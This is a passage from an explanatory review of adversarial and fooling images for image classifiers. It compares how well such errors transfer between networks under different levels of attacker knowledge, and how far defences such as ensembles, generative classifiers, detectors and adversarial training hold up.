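| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% | 87.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

Every generator changed more answers than the noise did, but sometimes only slightly more. Under the smaller limit, the generator trained on X-rays beat the noise by 17 percentage points on VGG-19 but by only about 4 on the other two networks. The success rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion come from the larger limit, where noise alone changed 40% to 61% of the answers. The noise may also have been a weak control, because Gaussian noise changes many pixels by much less than the limit allows, while a trained generator can change most of them by nearly the full amount.

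The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of about 99%, comes from a version that used much more knowledge, because its source classifier was trained on ImageNet, like the targets. In that version, the generator's own training images hardly mattered. With VGG-16 as the source and a limit of 10 levels, VGG-19's answer changed for 99.0% of photographs when the generator was trained on paintings, 99.6% when it was trained on comics and 99.4% when it was trained on ImageNet photographs.

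The source classifier mattered a lot. Generators trained on comics fooled VGG-19 88.8% of the time when the source was an ImageNet ResNet-152, but 48.5% when it was ChexNet.

Even ChexNet may contain some information about the target's data. Co and colleagues note that developers often reuse layers of ImageNet networks in networks for other tasks. A source classifier built this way would retain some of what the ImageNet network had learned.

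Gu and colleagues describe later methods that try to disrupt features that different models share. One of these, *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), starts from ImageNet and tests its perturbations on classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft.

### Output scores but no training images

Someone who can see the target model's output scores needs no images from its dataset. The evolutionary searches described earlier used these scores to find inputs that the model confidently assigned to chosen classes, but they needed as many as 50,000 queries per class.

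Causing any error at all takes far fewer queries. Co and colleagues needed fewer than ten on average for each success when their search used earlier results to choose the next Perlin pattern. When they tried all 1,000 patterns on each photograph, at least one fooled VGG-19 for 98.3% of the photographs. That figure assumes the searcher can check every attempt, so it doesn't apply to someone who knows nothing about the target. For comparison, the best of 10,000 random noise patterns fooled the same network for 57.1% of the photographs.

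These searches show that hiding the training data offers little protection as long as someone can query the network freely. They don't demonstrate transfer, because they run on the same network they are meant to fool.

### Twenty photographs

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) considers a searcher who cannot make any queries. The searcher has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the photograph to be altered, and must build a source model from them.

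An ordinary classifier is a poor choice for this because it memorises 20 images without learning much that applies to others. The team instead used auto-encoders, which compress an image and then redraw it. The most successful version had to redraw every image of a class as one particular photograph of that class, which requires learning what separates the two classes.

They altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs in this way and measured the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks. Lower accuracy means more error transfer.

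| Source model | Training images | Accuracy, pixel changes up to 10% of the brightness range | Accuracy, pixel changes up to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | none | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Auto-encoder that redraws the same image | 20 | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Auto-encoder that redraws one image per class | 20 | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.3% | 39.2% |

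Attacks using 20 photographs did more damage than attacks using a source model trained on the targets' entire dataset with the larger limit, but less with the smaller one. The comparison may also favour the 20 photographs, because Li and colleagues added a step to their own method to improve transfer and describe only a standard gradient search for the ResNet-50.

The ordinary classifier's row is a rough baseline. Its perturbations obeyed the same limits but lowered accuracy by only about six percentage points, so the size of the changes alone cannot explain the rest of the table. More surprisingly, the auto-encoder trained only to redraw its input, without class labels, produced perturbations that lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points under the larger limit. Like the generic textures result, this suggests that much error transfer depends on low-level patterns that have little to do with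 particular classes.

The searcher in this experiment still knew something about the target's data, because the photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which has the same classes and sources as the training set. A similar result with 20 photographs taken independently of ImageNet would be stronger evidence that little knowledge is enough.

The team found a similar pattern with faces. Using ten images of two people at a time, they lowered the accuracy of a commercial celebrity recognition system from 100% to 15.4%, about the same as with a source model trained on millions of faces (14.3%). Under the smaller limit, using ten images was clearly less effective, lowering accuracy to 33.7%, compared with 21.9% using the model trained on millions of faces.

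### A substitute trained on the target's answers

A searcher who can query the target can also train a substitute on its outputs and look for mistakes there instead. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the searcher sees only the class the target predicts, not the probabilities, and doesn't know the target's design or training data.

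The searcher starts with a very small set of suitable images, such as ten of each handwritten digit, which need not come from the target's training data. The searcher has the target label these images and trains the substitute on the labeled set. The searcher then makes new images by varying the old ones in directions that change the substitute's answer, has the target label those too, and repeats the process.

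Papernot and colleagues used their substitute models to make small perturbations that caused errors in 84.24% of cases on a classifier hosted by MetaMind, 96.19% on one hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. They counted any change of class, so these figures measure how often errors transferred. The number, type and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference.

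These hosted classifiers were fairly simple. Liu and colleagues point out that the researchers had supplied the training data themselves, and that this line of work used small datasets of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The substitute did not learn from the hidden training set, but the results do not show how many queries a similar search would need against an ImageNet network.

The choice of images also matters. When the team sent Gaussian noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. This fits the failed attempt, mentioned earlier, to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on noise. However, *DaST* (2020) introduced a way to train a substitute without any real data and tested it on both local networks and an online service.

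Substitutes are weaker evidence of shared mistakes between separately trained models than they may seem. A substitute learns from the target's answers, so it can pick up the target's own quirks as well as what any model would learn from the same data. Both help an attacker, but the target's quirks would not make two independent classifiers fail together.

### The same dataset, and the difference between any mistake and a chosen one

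A searcher who has the target's training dataset can train source models on it without querying the target. In this setting, Liu and colleagues compared causing any error (an untargeted attack) with causing a particular error (a targeted attack). They used 100 photographs that all five of their ImageNet networks classified correctly, and for each one picked a wrong class with a very different meaning from the correct one.

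| How the team altered the photographs | Second network gives any wrong class | Second network gives the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14–33% | 0% |
| Search on one network | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Search on four networks together | 94–100% | 11–46% |

Having the right dataset was thus enough for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones. When the search used one network, larger changes to the images did not help, since another network then assigned the chosen class to at most 5% of them. Searching on four networks helped a great deal, though the targeted images needed larger changes than the untargeted ones.

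The size of the change mattered for untargeted attacks too. A search that made only the smallest changes fooled its source network every time, but other networks classified 84% to 100% of the altered photographs correctly.

To see why the two kinds of attack differ so much, the team added varying amounts of two patterns to one photograph of an anemone fish. One pattern followed VGG-16's gradient and the other was random. They then mapped the answer each network gave for every combination.

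The area in which a network answered "anemone fish" was small and had much the same outline for all five networks. Any change that leaves this area causes an error, and a change large enough to leave it on one network will often leave it on the others. Further out, the networks gave different wrong answers, and even the three ResNets differed from each other. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across its whole map, so most labels that someone might aim for could not be produced with those two patterns.

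The networks' gradients were also nearly perpendicular to one another. The earlier example of two linear classifiers suggests that searching on several networks at once is most useful when their gradients have so little in common.

Liu and colleagues also tried their images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted images made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the original object, but only 18% received labels close in meaning to the chosen class. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The team judged the matches by eye, so the figures are approximate, but the gap between how often the images caused any error and how often they caused the chosen one is as clear as on ImageNet networks.

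The evolved CPPN images more easily led a second network to predict the chosen class, even though the search had used only one network. One probable reason is that they contain no original object that could lead the network to predict the correct class instead. The search methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

### Full access to the network, with images from elsewhere

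In the reverse case, the searcher knows everything about the model but starts from images unrelated to its training data. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Better the Devil you Know*, using 11 networks, each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training dataset, they took starting images from five outside sources: the other two datasets, the labelled photographs in VOC12, 10,000 photographs from the internet, and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. They made sure the outside photographs showed none of the network's classes.

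They made small changes to each outside image so that the network would assign it to a chosen class. In some tests they chose the class at random, and in others the one with the lowest predicted probability. They did not study untargeted attacks, partly because an outside image has no correct class to move it away from.

The study distinguishes two levels of access. With full access, the searcher has the network's weights, knows about any defences and can see the training and test data. With query access, the searcher sees only the network's probabilities for each input and must use them to estimate which pixel changes would help. The main results all assume full access, although the search itself uses the weights and not the training images.

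On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, changes of up to 8 brightness levels almost always produced the chosen class, whether the search started from CIFAR-10 images or outside ones. For a base rate, Sehwag and colleagues also measured the network's output on the unaltered outside images. The table shows the average probability it gave to the least and most likely classes.

| Outside images | Unaltered, least favoured class | Unaltered, most favoured class | Altered, lowest average for any chosen class |
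|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0% | 62% | 99% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1% | 29% | 99% |
| VOC12 photographs | 2% | 17% | 99% |
| Internet photographs | 0% | 20% | 99% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 97% | 99% |

The row for noise shows how the two goals differ. This network gave one class an average probability of 97% on unaltered noise, so finding a confident mistake required no knowledge of the data or the weights. But the searcher could not choose the class, and some classes almost never came up. With the weights, the searcher could get any of the ten classes at 99% confidence from the same noise.

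Someone who has a network's weights therefore doesn't need its training images to find an input that it confidently misclassifies as a chosen class. Networks trained to resist small perturbations were often easier to fool when the search started from images outside their dataset than from images in it, perhaps because that training had used only images from the dataset.

Sehwag and colleagues ran their search on each network directly, so they did not measure whether an altered outside image would fool a second network. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 search for transferable fooling images. In its main tests, another network often assigned the images the chosen class, but all the networks were trained on ImageNet. The searches that used only textures, unrelated images or 20 photographs needed much less knowledge of the training data, but their success rates measure how often ordinary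 photographs lost their original label, not how often two networks confidently assigned a meaningless image to the same class.

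## Do defences that change only the model stop the shared mistakes?

Changing only the model usually doesn't stop the shared mistakes in the usual kinds of classifier. A classifier can still make confident mistakes after developers average it with other networks, filter out its low-confidence answers or train it on perturbed images. But some changes to the model do help. One unusual kind of network, trained on handwritten digits, gave only about 10% confidence to meaningless images that a more conventional version, trained on the same digits, classified with near certainty. Newer designs also got up to 28% of ImageNet-A right without any new training photographs, compared with about 2% for ResNet-50.

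### The argument in premises

The case against these defences can be put as a short argument:

1. Models share mistakes because the training data reward certain misleading patterns.
2. Any model that fits the data well learns those patterns.
3. Replacing the model but keeping the data therefore leaves the mistakes in place.

The experiments with relabelled images support the first premise, since networks learned to classify ordinary photographs from patterns people could not see. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning similar functions for the same task, which supports something close to the second premise. But the second premise covers *any* model, so one accurate model that avoids the shared mistakes would refute it.

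There are two ways to test a defence. The easier test uses inputs made to fool other networks and measures whether they also fool the defended model. The harder test uses inputs made specifically to fool the defended model. A model that passes only the easier test no longer shares the other networks' mistakes, but it may have new ones.

### Averaging several networks

Averaging many networks should cancel out the quirks of each one, but not what they have in common. In the earlier example of linear classifiers with equally large shared and accidental parts, an input aimed at one model made that model 98.6% confident. An input of the same length aimed at the average of twelve such models still produces 95.8% confidence. With more models, the figure approaches 95.3%, the confidence due to the shared part alone.

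Goodfellow and colleagues tested a group of twelve MNIST networks that differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the units randomly switched off during training. Small perturbations designed against all twelve made the group misclassify 91.1% of digits, compared with 89.4% for a single network of this type under the same limit on perturbation size. When the perturbations targeted only one member, the group still misclassified 87.9%. These figures measure error transfer, and the paper does not report how confident the group was.

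*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* tested a more varied group, and *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the results. The search evolved CPPN images against AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and scored each image by the three networks' average confidence. After 4,000 generations, it had found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even if two networks give an image 100%, the third must give it at least 70% for the average to reach 90%, so all three networks gave high confidence to the same meaningless image for almost a quarter of the classes.

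The median score over all 1,000 classes was 65.2%, but an image could score 66.7% without fooling all three networks, if AlexNet and CaffeNet were certain of the class and GoogLeNet gave it no probability. The median for AlexNet alone was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, so the group was apparently harder to fool, at least in a search of this length. The search used all three networks' answers, so it was a direct attack on the group and did not test whether the images would fool a new network.

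Averaging also did little to prevent confident mistakes on unfamiliar photographs. Groups of up to 30 ResNet-50s were on average more confident on ImageNet-O than on normal photographs.

### Networks that respond only near familiar inputs

A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds more weakly the farther an input is from the unit's learned centre, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network made no errors on random noise.

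The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits perturbed to fool it, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. (An RBF network's outputs need not add up to one, so its confidence in its top class can fall below 10%.) The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes on perturbed digits was 97.6%. As noted earlier, when both networks misclassified a digit, they often chose the same wrong class. If the RBF network's confidence was similarly low on those digits, the two networks shared few confident mistakes, even though they shared many wrong labels.

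But a shallow RBF network generalises poorly. Moving a handwritten 7 a few pixels to the side can take it far from the learned centre, although it is still clearly a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, but every version that resisted perturbations had a high error rate on its own training data. The second premise concerns only models that fit the data well, so these networks are not counterexamples.

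*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) comes much closer to a counterexample. Its network stores 2,000 learned patterns, each the size of an MNIST image. The network measures how well an image matches each pattern, raises the positive matches to a power n, and adds up the results as evidence for or against each digit. If one pattern matches 1.5 times as strongly as another, it counts 2.25 times as much when n is 2, but about 190,000 times as much when n is 30. A network with a low n can therefore become confident from many weak matches, while one with a high n depends almost entirely on its best matches.

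The learned patterns also change with the power. At low powers, most are features that help to recognise several digits, while at high powers, most resemble one whole digit. Krotov and Hopfield regard the low-power version as equivalent to a ReLU network.

Four versions trained on the same digits, with n set to 2, 3, 20 and 30, misclassified between 1.4% and 1.8% of ordinary test digits. For each version, 1,000 images were then made by starting from faint noise and following the gradient towards each of the ten digits. The images from the two low-power versions (n = 2 and 3) looked like meaningless speckle. The n = 2 version gave its own images an average confidence of 98.5%, and the n = 3 version was also very confident about those images. The two high-power versions gave the same images about 10%, the lowest possible confidence for the top class when there are ten.

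The n = 30 version also did well when the search targeted it directly, because the search produced readable digits instead of rubbish, and the other three versions recognised these digits too. The n = 30 version therefore did not share the confident mistakes that other accurate models trained on the same data had in common.

Krotov and Hopfield also made small-perturbation adversarial examples, stopping one step after each digit crossed the boundary between two classes. The n = 30 version correctly classified 97% of those made against the low-power versions. This is weaker evidence than the result with rubbish images, because an image that has only just crossed one model's boundary may easily fall on the right side of another's. Still, the low-power versions did misclassify each other's examples.

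All of this work used MNIST and networks without convolutional layers. The search for rubbish images used a fairly simple gradient method, so a different search might find some that fool the high-power version. Raising the power of the units in an ordinary deep network helped less than using the full design. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the claim that *any* accurate model must learn the same confident mistakes.

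### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns how probable an image is within each class and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(class | image) = p(image | class) × p(class) / [the same product, summed over all classes]

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether a generative model, which learns what digits look like, would recognise that a strange image is not a digit. Their test model, an MP-DBM (a kind of deep Boltzmann machine), misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits but 97.5% of digits with small perturbations. They conclude that being generative is not enough alone, though another form of generative training might still help.

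Like softmax, Bayes' rule only compares the classes on the list. Suppose a model gives an image of static a probability of e^−1000 as a 7, e^−1010 as a 3, and far less as any other digit. Both probabilities are tiny, but the first is about 22,000 times the second. If the digits are equally common, the model is more than 99.99% confident that the static is a 7. To reject the static, the classifier has to check how improbable the image is under every class.

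Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, built a classifier by training a separate image generator for each digit. To classify an image, their method searches for the closest match that each generator can produce and chooses the digit with the best match. Its confidence depends on how close that match is, so an image that resembles nothing the generators can produce gets low confidence.

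The generative classifier was tested on MNIST digits mixed with 31,460 handwritten characters from other alphabets, after characters that looked like digits were removed. An ordinary convolutional network gave its maximum confidence to 5,644 of these images, which included roughly half of the digits and 343 (about 1%) of the unfamiliar characters. No confidence threshold could exclude those 343 characters without also excluding every digit. With the generative classifier, a strict enough threshold removed all the errors.

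The generative classifiers were less accurate on ordinary digits than the convolutional network, at 97.81% with one kind of generator and 98.35% with another. Wang and colleagues therefore tried using the generators to reject unfamiliar images and the convolutional network to label the rest. The combination did at least as well as the convolutional network alone at every threshold. They did not search for images that fool the generators, and said much more work was needed to extend the method to harder images such as those in ImageNet. But the result fits the experiments by Golan and colleagues described earlier, in which a search for images that a generative model classified with confidence almost always produced a readable digit.

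### Can a generative classifier ignore a misleading pattern?

Generative models have improved a lot since then. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) studies misleading patterns in the training data. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, very few of the blond people are men, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair can learn to use gender as a cue. It then does badly on blond men.

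For images, the team used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Their classifier adds noise to an image, tries to remove it once for each class as if the image belonged to that class, and picks the class with the smallest error. For text, they used a language model that learns to predict the words of a comment given its class. They trained every model from scratch, so the generative and ordinary classifiers learned from the same examples.

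The table shows accuracy where the misleading pattern no longer helps. Depending on the dataset, this is accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, on data from a new source, or both. The middle column gives the best result from any ordinary classifier, including those trained with methods meant to counter misleading patterns.

| Dataset | Standard classifier | Best ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
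|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, though only narrowly on CelebA. On CivilComments, however, it was less accurate than the standard classifier on ordinary test data (79.8% compared with 90.6%).

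Size does not seem to explain the difference, although the diffusion model had about 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. Two models compared on CivilComments had the same architecture and number of parameters, and changing only what the model had to predict raised accuracy on the worst group from 35.7% to 61.4%.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model has to learn. Once an ordinary classifier can label most of its training examples using the misleading pattern, it gains little from learning anything else about them. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image or text, so it keeps learning about the relevant features too. On CivilComments, the training signal from typical examples soon faded in the ordinary model but not in the generative one.

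These results show that changing only the model can reduce its reliance on a misleading pattern in the data. They do not show whether the change prevents confident mistakes on meaningless images, because the team measured accuracy on real images and text. The team also did not test whether inputs that fool ordinary classifiers fool the generative ones. Diffusion classifiers are currently too slow for most uses because they must process each image many times for every class.

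### Detectors that look for low confidence

A developer can keep the classifier and add a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs. ODIN, one of the two detectors that Sehwag and colleagues tested, adjusts each input slightly and divides the class scores by 1,000 before applying softmax. Suppose the top score in a ten-class network leads each of the others by 10 for one image and by 20 for another. Ordinary softmax gives the top class nearly 100% for both images. After the division, the top class gets 10.09% for the first and 10.18% for the second, so a threshold can separate them.

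The second detector, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for artificial images generated near the edge of the training data. Those images add to the training data, so only ODIN is a model-only defence.

The researchers set both detectors to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images. ODIN then caught more than 78% of unaltered images from each outside source. But when they altered those images so that the network would confidently assign them to a randomly chosen class, most went undetected. The table gives the share that each detector missed, with changes of up to 8 or 16 brightness levels.

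| Outside images | ODIN, limit 8 | ODIN, limit 16 | Confidence-calibrated, limit 8 | Confidence-calibrated, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

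Both detectors treat high confidence as a sign that an image is familiar. A search for confident mistakes raises that confidence, so it defeats the detector as well as the classifier. ODIN's success on noise depended on the network it was protecting. With a different CIFAR-10 network, it missed nearly all the altered noise images.

The confidence-calibrated detector held up better, even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on how much an image could change. They suspect that their search got little useful guidance from the network's gradients, so a better search might still defeat the detector. The two detectors also used different networks, so the gap between them may not come only from the generated training images.

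The ImageNet-O results are closer to a transfer test than these direct attacks, because Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs with one ResNet-50 and then tried several detection methods on other networks. They first replaced softmax confidence with the largest raw score, which keeps the overall level of the scores, information that softmax discards. This lowered the detection score on DenseNet-121 from 16.1% to 15.8%, where chance is 16.67%, and made results slightly worse across more than ten networks. Training a ResNet to also recognise how an image had been rotated left its score at 16.2%. Adding a separate output trained to estimate confidence lowered it to 14.3%.

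### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training works well against the kind of input it prepares for. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, it reduced the error rate on examples with small adversarial perturbations from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network also misclassified only 19.6% of the examples made on the original network. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. But when the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

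The protection often fails for images from outside the training data. Sehwag and colleagues changed images by up to 8 brightness levels to try to make an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network give a randomly chosen wrong class. They succeeded for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet photographs, 54.9% of VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of noise images. MNIST digits were an exception, at 5.1%. For noise, the rate was only 7.1% when they aimed for the class the network considered least likely.

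They found the same weakness in a training method that comes with a mathematical guarantee. On an MNIST network trained this way, their attack succeeded 0.6% of the time when it started from digits and 72.1% of the time when it started from ImageNet photographs. The training makes the network's answers stable near handwritten digits, but it doesn't require low confidence or stable answers near photographs.

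Adversarial training may even make networks more likely to fail together. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarially trained ones. It used eight source models, four of each kind, to make small changes to 2,000 photographs, then tested the altered photographs on 16 larger target models. The table gives average accuracy, so a larger drop means that more errors transferred.

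| Source model → target model | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary → robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust → ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust → robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Robust networks resisted perturbations made on ordinary networks fairly well, but they were very vulnerable to perturbations made on each other. If every developer used robust networks, an attacker could train one too and make perturbations on it, and errors would transfer more often than they do between ordinary networks.

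Awad and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined which pixels influenced the networks' answers. For a photograph of an ostrich, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Different robust networks may therefore learn more similar patterns than ordinary ones do. In the example with two linear classifiers, this would be like shrinking the accidental parts of the weights, so a search would mostly exploit the shared part.

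The test was severe because the perturbations changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels, while the robust networks had trained on changes of at most 2. Robust source models also had only a small advantage over ordinary ones against some ordinary targets, and none against EfficientNet-B7. Goodfellow and colleagues' results on MNIST suggest the opposite. Examples made on their robust network fooled the original network only 40.9% of the time, whereas examples made on one ordinary network fooled the group of twelve 87.9% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the group included the source network. Both studies measured error transfer, so neither shows whether robust networks choose the same wrong class.

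Adversarial training did not help with difficult natural photographs either. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet-A, and its accuracy was 1.68%, slightly below the 2.17% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Newer designs on ImageNet-A

Other changes to the model alone did much better on ImageNet-A. Every photograph in it fooled a ResNet-50, so a new design's accuracy measures how many of those mistakes it avoids. Hendrycks and colleagues compared several training methods and designs. All of them used only ImageNet photographs, except in the last row.

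| Model | Change from the ordinary ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with Mixup | trains on blends of two images | 6.6% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | trains on images with patches from other images | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | adds a simple form of attention | 6.17% |
| Res2Net-50 | replaces the network's building blocks | 14.59% |
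| Res2Net-152 | new blocks and many more layers | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | vision transformer, with heavy alteration of training images | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | about ten times as many labelled photographs | 11.41% |

DeiT-base avoided more than a quarter of ResNet-50's mistakes without any new photographs, whereas the second premise implies that better designs should keep most of them. Changing the building blocks of a ResNet-50 also helped more than giving the original design ten times as much labelled data. Part of DeiT's gain may come from its training method rather than its architecture, since it uses Mixup, which added about four points to a ResNet, but both are model-only changes.

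These gains are a serious objection to the strong form of the argument, but DeiT-base still got most of the photographs wrong. A design could also avoid many of ResNet-50's mistakes and still share others with different transformers. A fairer test would be to collect a new set of photographs using DeiT-base as the filter and measure how often other recent designs fail on it.

Progress on confident mistakes was slower. Even DeiT-base's detection score on ImageNet-O was much closer to chance than to 100%. Results for later models would help separate the effects of model and data only if those models were trained on the same photographs.

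### Which form of the argument survives

The second premise is false as stated. The high-power memory networks fit MNIST about as well as the low-power ones but did not share the low-power networks' confident mistakes on rubbish images. The premise is also doubtful in theory, because a network with at least one hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that resists small perturbations, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Standard training does not require the network to learn one.

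Li and colleagues used an artificial task to show how models can learn different solutions from the same data. Each example has one reliable feature that identifies the class perfectly, one misleading feature that agrees with the class 90% of the time, and other features that are just noise. The team compared logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative one. In one version of the task, both were about equally accurate on ordinary test examples. But logistic regression relied heavily on the misleading feature until it had thousands of training examples, while the generative classifier almost ignored it after 16.

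Both solutions fit the data, and the training method determined which one each model found. But when the reliable feature was noisier, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary examples and on those where the misleading feature pointed to the wrong class. The best choice of model therefore also depends on the data.

Networks trained by the usual methods only to tell classes apart tend to learn many of the same misleading patterns from the same data. Retraining such a network from a new random start, averaging several of them or setting a threshold on their confidence doesn't change the training objective, so they still share many of these mistakes. A defence that changes only the model is more likely to work if it changes what the model has to learn or makes it less confident on inputs unlike its training data.

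The evidence that such a defence works against confident mistakes on meaningless images comes almost entirely from handwritten digits. A useful next test would be to give the CPPN images that fooled AlexNet and GoogLeNet to a diffusion classifier trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and then search for new images that fool it. If both attempts to fool it failed, even the weaker argument would apply only to ordinary classifiers, and developers would have a way to avoid these mistakes without changing their data.

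## Do changes to the training data stop the shared mistakes?

Changing the training data can stop confident mistakes on inputs similar to those added, usually with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. It sometimes also stops mistakes on other kinds of input, especially when the added images are varied, but it has never done so for all kinds. In most of the experiments, researchers retrained one network and then looked for new mistakes in it. This shows whether mistakes remain, but usually not whether two retrained networks would still share them.

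### A class for fooling images

An obvious remedy is to show the network the images that fooled it and label them as belonging to none of the classes. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with their evolved CPPN images:

1. Train a network on the original dataset.
2. Evolve images that the network confidently assigns to each class.
3. Add these images to the dataset as one extra class, "fooling images".
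4. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset and evolve new images against it.

On MNIST, the extra class began with 6,000 training images, about as many as each digit has. The team then repeated the process, adding 1,000 images each time, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* shows that this hardly helped: the median confidence for newly evolved images was 99.99% with the original network and above 97% with 12 of the 14 retrained ones. The medians for the fourth and seventh networks in the series were lower, at 72.5% and 76.1%, but those for the networks that followed them were back at 97.6% and 99.96%.

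For a single round of retraining on ImageNet, the team added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. The network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling unless fooling images were over-represented in this way. On MNIST, over-representing them made no difference.

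Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. Photographs have textures and shading that CPPN images lack, while digits are themselves simple arrangements of strokes.

A further test suggests that the ImageNet network had learned to recognise the style of CPPN images. The team gave it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from the Picbreeder website. It had not been trained on CPPN images like these, but it put 45 of them in the "fooling images" class. This helps explain why new CPPN images rarely fooled the network, but it also means that the network rejected pictures in which people could see an object. The team searched for new mistakes only with CPPN images, so the result does not show how the network would respond to static or to images made by gradient ascent.

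### Odd poses of thirty objects

A network should classify an upside-down school bus as a school bus rather than reject it. Alcorn and colleagues tested whether training on unusual poses teaches a network to do this. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. They added these to ImageNet as 30 new classes, one per object, and trained an AlexNet on the expanded dataset, using 1,300 poses from each new class.

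They then tested the network on a million new random poses of each object. They also tested it on seven objects that were not in its training data, each a different 3D model from the same class as one of the 30.

| Median over the objects | Ordinary AlexNet | AlexNet trained on odd poses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors, held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
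| Errors with confidence of at least 70%, objects used in training | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with confidence of at least 70%, held-out objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network learned the 30 objects very well but learned almost nothing general about how such objects look from odd angles. High-confidence errors on the held-out objects fell by about a third, so the training reduced confidence more than errors.

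Even the 6.7% may overstate what the network learned. All the added images had the same plain grey background, and Alcorn and colleagues warn that the network may have used it to separate the 30 new classes from the original 1,000. The network would then only have had to tell 30 objects apart, and colour or surface detail might be enough for that. An answer also counted as correct if it gave either the object's original class or its new one, so the network did not have to connect an overturned bus with an upright one.

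The team suggests that many more 3D objects might help, but good 3D models are expensive, and no public collection was large enough to test this.

### Noise that the network has learned to reject

Noise is easier to produce than 3D models because a computer can generate as much as anyone wants. The researchers who fed Gaussian noise to MNIST classifiers, in the experiment described earlier, trained a maxout network that made no errors on such noise, without losing accuracy on digits. But the network still made mistakes when they moved the noise one small step in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class.

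Hein and colleagues studied the same problem in more detail. They made half of their noise by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing pixel values uniformly at random. They then blurred it, which gives it larger patches of light and dark, and stretched the contrast back to the full range. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a penalty for confidence on these images:

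loss = average classification loss on training images + λ × average of log(top confidence) on noise

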